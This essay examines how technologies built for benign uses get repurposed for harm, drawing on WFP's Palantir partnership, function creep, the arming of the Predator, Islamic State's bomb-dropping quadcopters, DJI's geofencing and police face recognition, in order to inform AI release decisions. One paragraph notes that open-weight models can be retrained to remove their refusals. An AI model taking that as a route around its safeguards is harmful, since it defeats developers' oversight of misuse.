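# How technologies deployed for benign purposes are repurposed for harmful ones, and what this means for releasing AI systems

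## What counts as repurposing a technology?

Repurposing means putting a technology, dataset or model to a use other than the one for which its makers or owners introduced it. Much repurposing is harmless and some is valuable, but a tool that people accepted for one reason can also be used for policing, war or fraud. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face that possibility whenever they make a release decision, which covers whether to make a system available, to whom, in what form and under what conditions. Writers use several terms for such repurposing, and the terms differ in meaning.

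In February 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that distributes food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics company best known for its work in intelligence and immigration enforcement. The stated purpose was to lower the cost of feeding some 90 million people in about 80 countries by using Palantir's Foundry platform to bring together operational data from across the agency. An earlier pilot with Palantir had supported Optimus, a WFP tool that compares foods by nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost. In Iraq, Optimus helped cut the cost of a food basket by more than 10 percent through small changes of commodity or supplier.

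Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* reports that WFP also keeps SCOPE, a biometric database of aid recipients, which held data on 30 million people at the time. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* reports that Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety when they heard of the partnership. Palantir's ties to US intelligence made it look possible that the workers were supplying data to American agencies, and the Assad government might punish them for it. But nobody reported that Palantir had access to the personal data. WFP's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said at the launch that the pooled data would include records of distributions to recipients but nothing that identified a person, according to *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*, an IRIN report reprinted by Domaining Africa.

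Seven years later the position is much the same. Global Digital Justice Forum's *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), an open letter against the partnership, argues that data on food routes and population movements could help someone restrict civilians' access to food, but concedes that there is no proof anyone has used it that way. The letter quotes a WFP director's statement that no recipient data passes through the Palantir software. It also cites an investigation by Tech for Bad, which found that WFP's own reporting lists its Palantir-built logistics system among the applications that work alongside SCOPE. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipient data in the system as aggregate, which could be consistent with WFP's denial, since totals for a district contain no names. The Syrian workers feared that somebody might repurpose the database, but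 on the public evidence nobody has.

### Repurposing, dual use, misuse and function creep

Repurposing is an act, and it need not hurt anyone. Kornweitz mentions a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses radio signals in the Wi-Fi range to measure the vital signs of people in retirement homes. Engineers introduced Wi-Fi to carry data, but few people would object if a nurse used the same kind of signal to monitor a patient's breathing with the patient's consent.

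A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both civilian and military ends or, in a wider sense, for both beneficial and harmful ones. Another of Kornweitz's examples is a model that recognises tents in satellite images. An aid agency can use it to estimate the population of a refugee camp, and an army could presumably use it to count an enemy's tents. The model is dual-use as soon as it works, but it is repurposed only if an army actually uses it this way.

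Most people use "misuse" to mean use that breaks a rule binding the user, such as a law, a contract or the supplier's usage terms. Goldberg and Loy report that in 2026 intruders broke into the application through which people in Gaza register for WFP aid, exposing names, identity and mobile numbers, and location data from about 600,000 households. The intrusion was already misuse, but whether it is also repurposing depends on what the intruders do with the data. Repurposing can also happen without misuse. A government that passes a law allowing its police to search a health register has repurposed the register without breaking any rule, and the people in it may be worse off than after many breaches of contract.

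Function creep is a narrower idea than repurposing and concerns data systems. *Function creep and privacy*, a summary from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, describes two ways it happens. A system meant for one purpose can be given new functions, or data gathered for one function can be linked to a system that has another. Criminal records in the United States are an example of the second. Courts and police create them to process cases, and companies then turn them into background reports and predictive risk scores. *Criminal data function creep* compared the public and private records of 104 New Jersey residents and drew on interviews about those records. It found data that was wrong, data that was misleading, and data that the people concerned had no way of knowing.

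### Koops's definition

Scholars used the phrase "function creep" for years without defining it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) says that hundreds of publications a year use the phrase, but that no one had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

A change is *transformative* only if it is a change in kind, not just in scale. A court that adds another million cases to its register is still using the register for the same purpose. If a company sells landlords a risk score computed from those cases, the records are being used for a new purpose.

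Koops describes function creep as "imperceptibly transformative", meaning that the transformation goes unnoticed, though the steps themselves may be visible. People can watch a database gain a new field, a new user and a link to another database, and still not notice that these additions have made it a different sort of system. For Koops, this distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation. Both may change what a system does, but part of the worry with function creep is that nobody has properly acknowledged that the change calls for discussion.

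The change is therefore *contestable*. People who accepted the old activity never had a chance to debate the new one, and they can fairly ask for that debate now. A community might consider the new use and approve it, so a contestable change isn't necessarily wrong. The word "creep" is less neutral. Koops notes that it connotes stealth and uncanniness, and someone who applies it to a system is usually complaining that no debate took place.

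The definition of function creep rightly excludes many kinds of repurposing. A person who straps an explosive to a camera drone has repurposed the drone, but the change is sudden and obvious, and it is made to an aircraft rather than a data system. Function creep is therefore the wrong term for many of the best-known cases of harmful reuse, although it fits some cases involving faces, records and databases quite well.

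### Is reuse the exception or the rule?

Kornweitz thinks the vocabulary of "function creep" is misleading. He argues that face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed", because the ability to expand what they do is one of their core features. Anyone who sells or builds such a system should therefore expect that some later use will infringe somebody's rights. Calling that later use "creep" treats a routine event as an anomaly and implies that the designers otherwise have the system under control. Kornweitz says this belief in control by design is what lets function creep happen. He also asks who decided what the "proper" purpose was, and suspects it was usually whoever holds power over the system.

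Kornweitz's main evidence is the WFP case, in which no algorithm changed and no personal data moved, yet a merely possible use frightened aid workers. His other example, by contrast, is a repurposing that he says exposed an injustice. Researchers took a system that scores patients' health risks and brought in race, a variable the system itself did not use. They found that it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

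Part of Kornweitz's objection doesn't apply to Koops, whose definition doesn't require function creep to be rare. Function creep can happen every week and still go unacknowledged each time, and the more often it happens, the more useful it is to have a word that marks it as needing debate. Kornweitz also has to broaden the term to cover the Syrian case. He grants that the system's proper activity didn't change, and if a feared use is enough, then any rumour about a database counts as function creep. It seems better to say that the workers faced a real danger, which arose from dual use and from WFP's choice of company.

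His point about expectation is harder to answer. A supplier that advertises flexibility as the reason to buy its product can hardly claim to be surprised when a customer finds a new use for it. *Function creep and privacy* also supports him, because it describes some function creep as deliberate. Its Dutch text says that the side effects of a measure need not be unforeseen, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 governments accepted a loss of privacy for the sake of a supposedly higher interest.

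Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, describe an older disagreement about what drives these changes. One school holds that surveillance technology spreads by a logic of its own, while another attributes the spread to users' creativity. Kornweitz's claim draws on both, since designers leave a system open and then somebody has to want the new use and be in a position to carry it out. If that is right, a general warning that "this could be repurposed" will nearly always be true but will seldom be much help unless it specifies by whom and for what.

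### Three questions to put to each case

We can make warnings about repurposing more exact by asking what people reused (a device, data, a trained model, a method or a service), who reused it (the owner, a customer, a state or a stranger), and how much they had to change.

The kind of thing being repurposed affects what anyone can do afterwards. A device is one object in one place. Data can be copied elsewhere while the original stays where it was, so its owner may never notice. No one can withdraw a method once it is published, but a supplier can stop providing a service. A trained model is an awkward case because it can carry what it learned from data into places where the data never goes. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP* (2019) raised this concern early. It treated the models Palantir might extract from the data as a greater danger than Palantir's receiving the data, and asked WFP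 to limit Palantir's ability to apply such models elsewhere. It also warned that merging harmless-looking datasets can reveal who people are, which it called the "mosaic effect", so removing names would not be enough to protect them.

Responsibility for a reuse, and what could have prevented it, depend partly on who did it. An owner who extends its own system can explain itself to the people affected. A customer is bound by a contract. A state may have the legal power to override both, and an outsider has no relationship with any of them. WFP's critics worried mainly about a supplier and the state behind it. In the Gaza breach, the unauthorised users were outsiders. WFP's own auditors had already identified that risk in WFP (2023), which reported security weaknesses that left recipients' personal data open to breaches and unauthorised access.

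People most often skip the question of how much a technology has to change to be repurposed. In another of Kornweitz's examples, a system controls workers' access to company grounds. An employer can use it to track attendance just by reading the entry log differently, but someone has to add a capability before it can check whether workers are wearing face masks. When reuse takes almost no work, the original maker has supplied nearly everything the new user needed. If it takes a lot of work, the new user might have managed with a different starting point, so the release carries less marginal risk, meaning that it adds less to what people could already do.

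For AI models, the answers to all three questions depend largely on where the model is. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send requests and receive outputs over a network. The provider can usually monitor use, refuse some requests and close accounts, although a banned user may return under another name. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them by further training, which can include removing the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. The provider may take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies, and it generally cannot see whether users follow any terms it attached. The same access has advantages, since researchers can inspect the model and small organisations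 can adapt it without asking permission or sending their data to anyone.

### A rule about data

One legal restriction on repurposing is purpose limitation. Under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. A clinic that collects addresses to send appointment letters may not sell them to an advertiser just because it has them.

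The rule covers only personal data, not drones or published methods, and whether it should extend to trained models is disputed. Kornweitz points out that even for data, it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the rule in the name of national security. He discusses a proposal by two legal scholars to build the rule into police software, so that a predictive system pauses when a new use looks incompatible until a person approves it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can also hurt people, such as those who cannot get their documents until the system runs.

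### Who decides that a use is harmful?

The definition of repurposing does not require harm, so we can establish who reused what without first settling whether a particular war is just. This helps because in several of the cases that matter most, the parties agree on the facts and disagree about whether anything bad happened. Military uses are the clearest example, since a lawful one may protect one population and endanger another, and the supplier may regard it as the best thing its product does. In a 2020 filing quoted by Kornweitz, Palantir told investors "We have chosen sides", meaning that the United States and its allies use its software and their adversaries cannot have it. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, speaks of a "moral debt" that American technology companies owe their country. The Global Digital Justice Forum argues that a food agency should have nothing to do with Palantir because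 of those same customers.

Palantir, which took early money from the venture arm of the Central Intelligence Agency, moved from security work into food aid, so the WFP case is not the story of a civilian firm that drifted into war. Refusing a new use also has victims, though they are harder to name. WFP expected Optimus to save as much as $100 million a year once it was in wider use, which could buy a large number of meals. In Devex's *A fine line between data misuse and missed use*, Robert Kirkpatrick, who directed the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, called for a public debate, over concrete cases, about where the line between misuse and missed use falls.

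## How did drones built to watch or film become weapons?

The Predator made armed drones famous, but the US Defense Department originally ordered it for reconnaissance, and the Air Force later put missiles on it. Small camera drones, by contrast, were civilian products that companies sold to hobbyists, farmers and film crews. Armed groups and armies then used them to direct artillery and drop explosives, although the largest manufacturer objected.

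### A reconnaissance aircraft with room for weapons

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb guns shelling Sarajevo. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of government documents with commentary, traces the Predator drone to that complaint. In July 1993 John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, asked for a drone that could carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors, fly 500 miles, stay over an area for at least 24 hours and send back pictures by satellite. General Atomics, a California company, first flew the Predator a year later, and in 1995 NATO was using it over Bosnia.

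The Predator's manufacturer considered arming it well before the US military did. Whittle (2011) reports in *Predator's Big Safari* that Thomas Cassidy, who ran the company's aircraft business, had expected from the drone's earliest days to arm it at some point. His engineers built attachment points into the wings for loads that might include munitions. The company had also used the name Predator before, for a flying bomb that it displayed at an air show in 1988 and then abandoned. The drone still counts as repurposed, because the US military introduced it for surveillance and used it almost solely for that until 2001.

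In the spring of 1999, NATO's air war against Serbia over Kosovo gave the Air Force a reason to change the Predator drone. To protect its pilots, NATO kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet, where cloud often hid the ground. A Predator could fly below the cloud and find a tank, but the pilots overhead couldn't see its video. Controllers in Italy who could see it had to describe the tank's location by radio. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009), they might direct a pilot to a building with an orange roof in an area where many roofs were orange.

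On 14 April 1999 the Air Force gave Big Safari, its office for modifying special aircraft quickly, three weeks to fit the Predator with a laser designator, which marks a target with a beam that a guided bomb from another aircraft can follow. The engineers replaced the Predator's camera turret with one that the Navy was buying for its helicopters. They had it flying by 4 May, but it was damaged when the landing gear collapsed. Eight days later they tried again with a second turret, and three of four bombs hit their targets. On 2 June, the day before Serbia agreed to peace terms, an operator using a Predator over Kosovo watched a Serb military vehicle drive into a barn or garage. The operator marked the building with the laser, and an attack aircraft bombed it.

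The Predator still carried no weapon, but it had already helped to destroy a target. After the war, the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which managed the fleet, took the laser turrets off and put them in storage because they weren't an official requirement for the aircraft. This is nearly the opposite of function creep, because the organisation went back to the old use when nobody was pushing for the new one.

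### General Jumper's decision

General John Jumper, who had commanded US air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and was furious to learn that the lasers were in storage. On 1 May 2000 his headquarters announced that it would arm the Predator, which had been only a reconnaissance aircraft, and called this "the next logical step". Congressman Curt Weldon had used the same phrase for the idea in 1996, when the Pentagon opposed it.

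Jumper chose the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile of about 100 pounds that Army helicopters fired at tanks. The Air Force was developing two light weapons, but neither would be ready in quantity for years. The Army had more than 11,000 Hellfires in stock, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In July, Jumper's staff offered him a fast plan and a slower, less risky one. He ordered both and found $3 million to pay for them.

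The engineers had to strengthen the wings and adapt a helicopter launcher to hold one missile under each. They fitted a new turret that combined video cameras with a laser. They also rewrote software in both the missile and the aircraft, because the Hellfire was designed to be launched from below 2,000 feet and the Predator usually flew at about 15,000. At first nobody knew whether firing a missile would bring down such a light aircraft. A consultant to Big Safari worked out how to route the control signal through satellites and a transatlantic cable, so that a crew in the United States could fly the Predator over Afghanistan. All these changes took expert work, but the Predator already had the endurance and live video that made the armed version valuable.

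A legal problem delayed the project longer than the engineering did. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,300 miles. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. An armed Predator nearly fit that definition, and the State Department's general counsel concluded that it would be banned. While the question was open, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft. Its engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and wired the launcher to the fuselage so they could at least test the electronics.

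Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator on the White House's National Security Council, had worked at the State Department when the two countries negotiated the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, he pointed out that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator was a platform with landing gear that came home after a mission. His distinction is reasonable, but the Pentagon both wanted the weapon and approved it. It cleared the project on 21 December 2000, and its written reasons were still secret in 2014.

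On 23 January 2001, the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a hilltop and fired a Hellfire missile without a warhead, hitting a tank three miles away. They repeated the test with the Predator in flight on 16 February, and five days later they fired a live missile from the air.

### The hunt for bin Laden

After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998, the White House wanted to capture or kill its leader, Osama bin Laden. In September 2000 an Air Force team began flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). On the first flight, on 7 September, the camera filmed a man whom analysts believed to be bin Laden, and they thought they saw him again on 28 September. Submarines were supposed to fire cruise missiles if the drone found him, but none was in position on 28 September.

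The documents show that Jumper announced his decision to arm the Predator four months before its first flight over Afghanistan, and the reason he gave was the difficulty of hitting moving targets in Kosovo. This contradicts some accounts that treat these sightings as the reason, including Air & Space Forces Magazine's report that he asked for the Hellfire after learning of film that almost certainly showed bin Laden. But the sightings did give the CIA a reason to want the armed version. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later testified that Air Force and CIA officers began to discuss adapting it so that they could act promptly the next time. The CIA paid for a mock adobe house in the California desert, where Big Safari tested whether a Hellfire would kill a man indoors. Often it would not have, because the missile was designed to pierce armour and tended to go through the wall and bury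 itself in the floor.

On 11 July 2001 the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million to complete the Hellfire "demonstration" and develop tactics. The letter left out the money's real purpose, which according to the National Security Archive was to prepare for a possible mission to kill bin Laden. Also on 11 July, the deputy national security adviser directed the Pentagon and the CIA to have armed Predators ready for Afghanistan by 1 September.

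In early September 2001, officials were still arguing about whether the CIA could lawfully use an armed Predator. After the attacks of 11 September, a team took three of them to Uzbekistan within three days. On the night of 7 October, a crew in a control station in the car park of CIA headquarters used a Predator to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside, and fired a missile. It destroyed a vehicle and, according to Whittle, killed a couple of men "assumed to be Omar's bodyguards".

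### The case for armed drones, and the civilian dead

Problems in Kosovo and Afghanistan explain the military case for arming the Predator. A drone can watch one place for a day or more, so its crew has time to check who is there and can wait until bystanders leave. If the drone also carries the missile, nobody has to describe the target to a second pilot or wait for a submarine. A Hellfire has a much smaller warhead than the 500-pound bomb dropped on that Serb vehicle, and Whittle attributes the Predator's frequent use against individual leaders to its accuracy and low collateral damage. The aircraft also has no pilot on board who could be killed or captured.

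A precise missile goes where the crew sends it, but the crew may be wrong about who is there. In July 2016 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence published figures for strikes outside war zones such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reported that 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, which would make civilians roughly 2 to 5 percent of the dead. Drones carried out most of these strikes, but not all. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, used press reports, court papers and field investigations to estimate that 380 to 801 civilians died over the same years. The gap is wide partly because the government used intelligence that outsiders couldn't check, and partly because the two sides didn't always agree on who was a combatant.

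Even an exact count of civilian deaths would not settle whether armed drones saved civilian lives, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Defenders compare a Hellfire missile with the bomb or cruise missile that might otherwise have hit the same house, and the drone usually looks better. Critics ask whether the strike would have happened at all if it had meant risking a crew. If governments strike more often because they have drones, they could kill more bystanders in total even if each strike kills fewer.

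The US military certainly used the Predator more. The Air Force owned 16 when Jumper made his decision, and by February 2009 the fleet had flown 500,000 hours. By then the armed drone was a product in its own right, and General Atomics was also building a larger successor, the Reaper, which carries four Hellfires and two guided bombs.

### How the Islamic State acquired its drones

A quadcopter is a small aircraft with four rotors that can hover steadily, so it carries a camera well. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, first used commercial drones for reconnaissance and propaganda films. It also used them to correct mortar fire and to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul. These uses did not necessarily require changing the aircraft.

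Islamic State later began using its drones as weapons. In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers died when they examined a drone in which the group had hidden explosives. By January 2017 the group was publishing video of quadcopters dropping small munitions on troops and vehicles. In *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, Rassler (2018) found that the modifications were cheap and simple, and he considered the group's supply and organisation its real achievement. At its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month.

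Rassler traced the supply chain using two sets of evidence, which pointed to purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One set, from a US terrorism prosecution, showed that two Bangladeshi brothers had used technology firms they ran, including several registered in Britain, to buy parts and equipment from nine American and Canadian companies in 2014 and 2015. Much of it went to a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled. In a single day, one seller took twelve orders for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000 in total. Rassler says the purchases appear to have been legal, but he faults the sellers for not asking questions. Investigators believed the group wanted these goods to work on countering American drones, so the purchases don't directly explain the drones it used as bombers.

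The second set of evidence comes from drones found on the battlefield. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that tracks weapons, traced nine of them to seven retailers in or operating from Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Someone bought one through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and investigators later found it in northern Iraq. Nine drones is a small sample, and none of the seven retailers appears in the court records. Rassler concludes that the group probably had several supply networks, some still unidentified.

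Holding territory allowed the group to expand from a few aircraft to a fleet. It had cities, workshops and captured munitions, and it ran weapons production centrally, with standard specifications and inspectors. Its drone units filled in a four-page form for each mission, with checklists for before and after the flight. Forms from 2015 had a box for "bombing", so the group was planning such attacks at least a year before one killed anyone.

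US military officials believed that the bombs killed more than a dozen people. They wounded many more. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was treating at least ten drone casualties a day. These casualties were few compared with the rest of that battle's, but the commander of US Special Operations Command called the drones his most daunting problem of 2016, because for a time his side could only fight them with small arms. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme to find better defences. Iraqi government forces copied the technique and used it against the Islamic State. Few people would object to that use on the ground that the drones were sold for filming.

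### What DJI did about it

The best-known maker of these drones is DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, which by one estimate has 90 percent of the world consumer market. In a policy statement, DJI (2022) said that it does not market or sell its products for military use, does not service drones that it knows to be in military use, and opposes attempts to attach weapons to them. Its distributors must agree not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" to use the drones for military purposes. That wording does not cover buyers who hide their plans, as the Islamic State's purchasers did by presenting themselves as ordinary technology firms.

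On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI suspended business in both countries. Gordon (2022), in *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*, reports that Ukrainians were already using DJI drones to follow Russian convoys, and Russian forces were using them for surveillance in combat. A DJI spokesman said the company was acting on principle, to help make sure that nobody used its drones in combat, but the announcement itself cited a review of "compliance requirements". Bateman (2022), in *Drone maker DJI halts sales in Russia and Ukraine citing anti-war stance*, reports that fear of legal action also played a part. DJI was under commercial pressure too, since Europe's largest electronics retailer had stopped selling its products a month earlier.

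The suspension did not keep DJI's drones out of the war. In April 2023 the US Treasury said that Aeromotus, a dealer in the United Arab Emirates, had been exporting DJI products to Russia since the war began. DJI replied that its contracts forbade such sales and that its business relationship with Aeromotus had ended in December 2022. By DJI's account, then, Aeromotus remained a partner for about seven months after the suspension started.

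In November 2022, after the Pentagon had put DJI on a list of Chinese military companies, the company said "we cannot influence how our drones are being used once they leave our control." This was only partly true, because DJI had already built software that could stop its drones from flying. But it did have less control than a company whose product stays on its own computers.

### Geofencing and its removal

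Geofencing is software that compares a drone's position with a map and blocks or limits flight in certain areas. DJI introduced it in 2013, mainly to keep careless hobbyists away from places such as airports and prisons. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* explains how it worked in the United States. A drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, would slow down and hover if it reached the edge of one, and would land itself if it got in. A user with a good reason could apply to DJI to unlock a zone.

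In 2017 DJI used the same software to draw no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Rassler cites a technology journalist who doubted the zones would be effective, because a competent programmer could get round the block and many of the Islamic State's drones were home-made or assembled from parts. The zones also applied to everyone, including the Iraqi forces who flew the same models. In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister accused DJI of letting Russia use AeroScope, DJI's system for locating drones and their pilots, to find and attack Ukrainian operators. DJI called this "complete nonsense" but offered to block its drones over all of Ukraine, which would have grounded both sides' DJI drones.

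In January 2025 DJI removed the restricted zones for most of its drones in the United States, as it had in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier. American pilots now see a warning but can keep flying. The company argued that responsibility lies with the operator and that the law now requires drones to broadcast an identifying signal, which helps the authorities find offenders. It also said that waiting for DJI to unlock a zone had delayed rescue services. DJI described geofencing as having always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with software that kept a drone on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it doesn't require manufacturers to use geofencing.

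Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the change. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, he wrote of "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI said that the earlier change in Europe had brought no evidence of greater risk. Days before the American change, while geofencing was still in force, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Critics still took the collision as a warning. Temporary zones like the one around that fire work only if the drone has downloaded the latest map.

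This dispute was about accidents and trespass, and removing the American zones probably had little effect on anyone's ability to wage war. But the removal shows that a voluntary safeguard is fragile, because DJI had no legal duty to add the feature and was free to withdraw it.

### Ukraine and Sudan in 2026

Ukraine's armed forces have used DJI's Mavic, a folding camera drone sold in electronics shops, so widely that its name has become a category of military equipment. In November 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence innovation group, tested "Mavic-type" reconnaissance drones from nine Ukrainian manufacturers, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони на заміну Mavic пройшли тестування*. The Ukrainian company Vyriy advertises a range of up to 30 kilometres for its new model, about twice the Mavic's. But Ukraine still depends on Chinese supply, according to Laichter's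 *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (2026). China's updated export controls on drones and their components, including engines, autopilots and communication systems, took effect on 18 November 2026, as Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) had reported in advance.

Small drones have also become a serious danger to Ukrainian civilians. The United Nations monitoring mission there counted nearly 400 civilians killed and more than 2,600 injured by short-range drones between the invasion and the end of April 2025. That total includes drones built as weapons as well as converted camera drones.

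The figures from Sudan are higher. The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war there since 2023. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) gives the UN Human Rights Office's count of at least 2,230 civilians killed from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes. The UN total does not separate types of drone, and consumer quadcopters should not be blamed for all of these deaths. Arab News' *Drones are making Sudan’s war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that several foreign countries supply both sides with drones and that analysts blame advanced foreign models for the spread of strikes into densely populated areas.

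The evidence that consumer drones are part of the war is thinner. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed DJI Matrice models, made for civilian use, among the equipment it identified in Sudan. It found five social media posts that showed DJI drones or their footage, and concluded that both sides appeared to use them, including for attacks. DJI answered that it has no authorised resellers in Sudan and "is in no way contributing to the conflict". It may well have no authorised resellers there, but that proves little, since Rassler found that the Islamic State's drones reached Iraq through shops in other countries.

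### An owner's decision and a buyer's

The Air Force armed the Predator, a drone it already owned, with the manufacturer's willing help. The general who made the decision, the date and the budget are all known. Air Force leaders could have stopped the project by refusing the money, and Congress could have stopped it by withholding approval. Treaty lawyers did delay it. These checks were imperfect, as the letters of July 2001 show, but they existed because the aircraft belonged to a government with rules about new weapons.

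Each buyer decided separately to use quadcopters as weapons, usually without telling the seller, and DJI learned of it from battlefield reports. DJI could refuse further sales, repairs and modifications, but it couldn't recall drones that people already owned. Its one means of controlling those drones was geofencing, which applied to attackers and defenders alike. Without DJI, the Islamic State would still have had the fixed-wing drones it built itself, though these couldn't hover over a target. Consumer drones therefore added real risk, but less than the number of DJI aircraft on the battlefield would suggest.

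Arming the drones also took different amounts of work. The Air Force needed specialist engineers, a missile already in production and months of tests, which few organisations could have matched in 2000. The Islamic State needed a supply of finished aircraft and some workshops. Both, though, used drones to help kill people before they armed them. In 1999 a Predator marked a building for another aircraft's bomb, and the Islamic State used drone cameras to guide suicide drivers to their targets. A manufacturer that forbids customers to attach weapons therefore addresses only part of the problem, because an unmodified camera drone can also be used to direct fire.

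## How did facial recognition move from identity checks into policing?

Like the camera drones, face recognition needed almost no change before police could use it. The software that compares a traveller with her passport photograph can also search millions of photographs to identify a stranger. Police mainly needed access to large collections of photographs, which people had already supplied for other reasons, such as driving, travelling or keeping in touch with friends.

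### How software compares two faces

A facial recognition program first finds the face in an image, then turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, converts the adjusted image into a list of numbers. FaceNet, a system that three Google researchers published in 2015, uses 128 numbers, none of which represents a simple feature such as the width of a nose. During training, the researchers gave the network photographs in threes, two of one person and one of somebody else. They adjusted the network until the two lists for the same person were close together and the third was further away.

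To compare two faces, the program subtracts each number in one list from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences and adds them up. If the total is below a threshold the operator has chosen, the program reports a match. Two photographs of one person never give identical lists, because lighting, angle and age change how a face looks, so the threshold has to allow some difference. Raising the threshold catches more true matches but also produces more false ones. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as matches.

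### One passport or 200 million photographs

Verification checks one face against one claimed identity. Suppose a man presents a stolen passport at an airport gate where the software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The software makes only one comparison, so that is his chance of getting through. Most border agencies would accept that risk.

Identification searches for a face among many. If an officer photographs a stranger and searches 200 million images at the same threshold, the software makes 200 million comparisons:

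200,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 2,000 expected false matches

If the stranger's own photograph is in the database, it is probably somewhere among those 2,000. If it isn't, all of them are wrong.

The example assumes that every other photograph shows a different person, that the software reports everyone who passes the threshold, and that the average risk of a false match is the same for this face as for any other. The last assumption is the weakest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. Many of the algorithms it tested had the highest rates for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa. Relatives also resemble each other more than strangers do.

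Real systems reduce the number of false matches in several ways. For example, an operator can set a much stricter threshold. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 billion, a search of 200 million images gives 0.02 expected false matches, or one in every 50 searches. But a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more of the people it should find, especially when the picture is blurred or taken from the side. The best algorithms in NIST's tests keep both kinds of error low, missing fewer than 1 percent of people in large collections of police mugshots, but those photographs are posed and well lit.

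Many police systems instead return a fixed number of the most similar faces for an examiner to review. This shortens the list, but it may not include the right person. Operators can also search fewer photographs or ask for a second kind of evidence, such as a fingerprint.

US airports use a small gallery. Customs and Border Protection (CBP)'s Traveler Verification Service gathers existing photographs of the people booked on a flight and compares each passenger with that group. Despite the system's name, this is identification, but in a gallery of perhaps 300 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison, it would give 0.003 expected false matches per passenger. Much of the reason this number is so low is that the flight list limits the search, and an officer who meets somebody on a street has no such list.

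### Early money from police and intelligence agencies

Face recognition had links to intelligence and police work from its early years. In the 1960s the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues in California had people mark the eyes, mouth and other features on photographs so that a computer could compare the distances between them. In a 2020 history of the work in *Wired*, Shaun Raviv traced some of the funding to a front company for the Central Intelligence Agency. Bledsoe later tested a version on police mugshots.

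In 1993 the Defense Department's counterdrug office started FERET, a programme that funded facial recognition research and collected more than 14,000 photographs of 1,199 people. Its stated aim was to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. For years, researchers used the photographs to compare their methods, including those for civilian products.

Facial recognition was dual-use from the start, and much of the early funding came from those who wanted the less benign use. The case for calling its later history repurposing is that people gave their photographs to a licensing office, an airline programme or a social network, and someone else made them searchable.

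### Driving-licence photographs

American states began running face recognition on driver's licence photographs to catch people who applied for a second licence under a false name. A search for duplicates compares each new applicant with everyone already in the database, so the licensing offices had in effect built an identification system. To identify someone with it, police only needed permission to submit that person's photograph.

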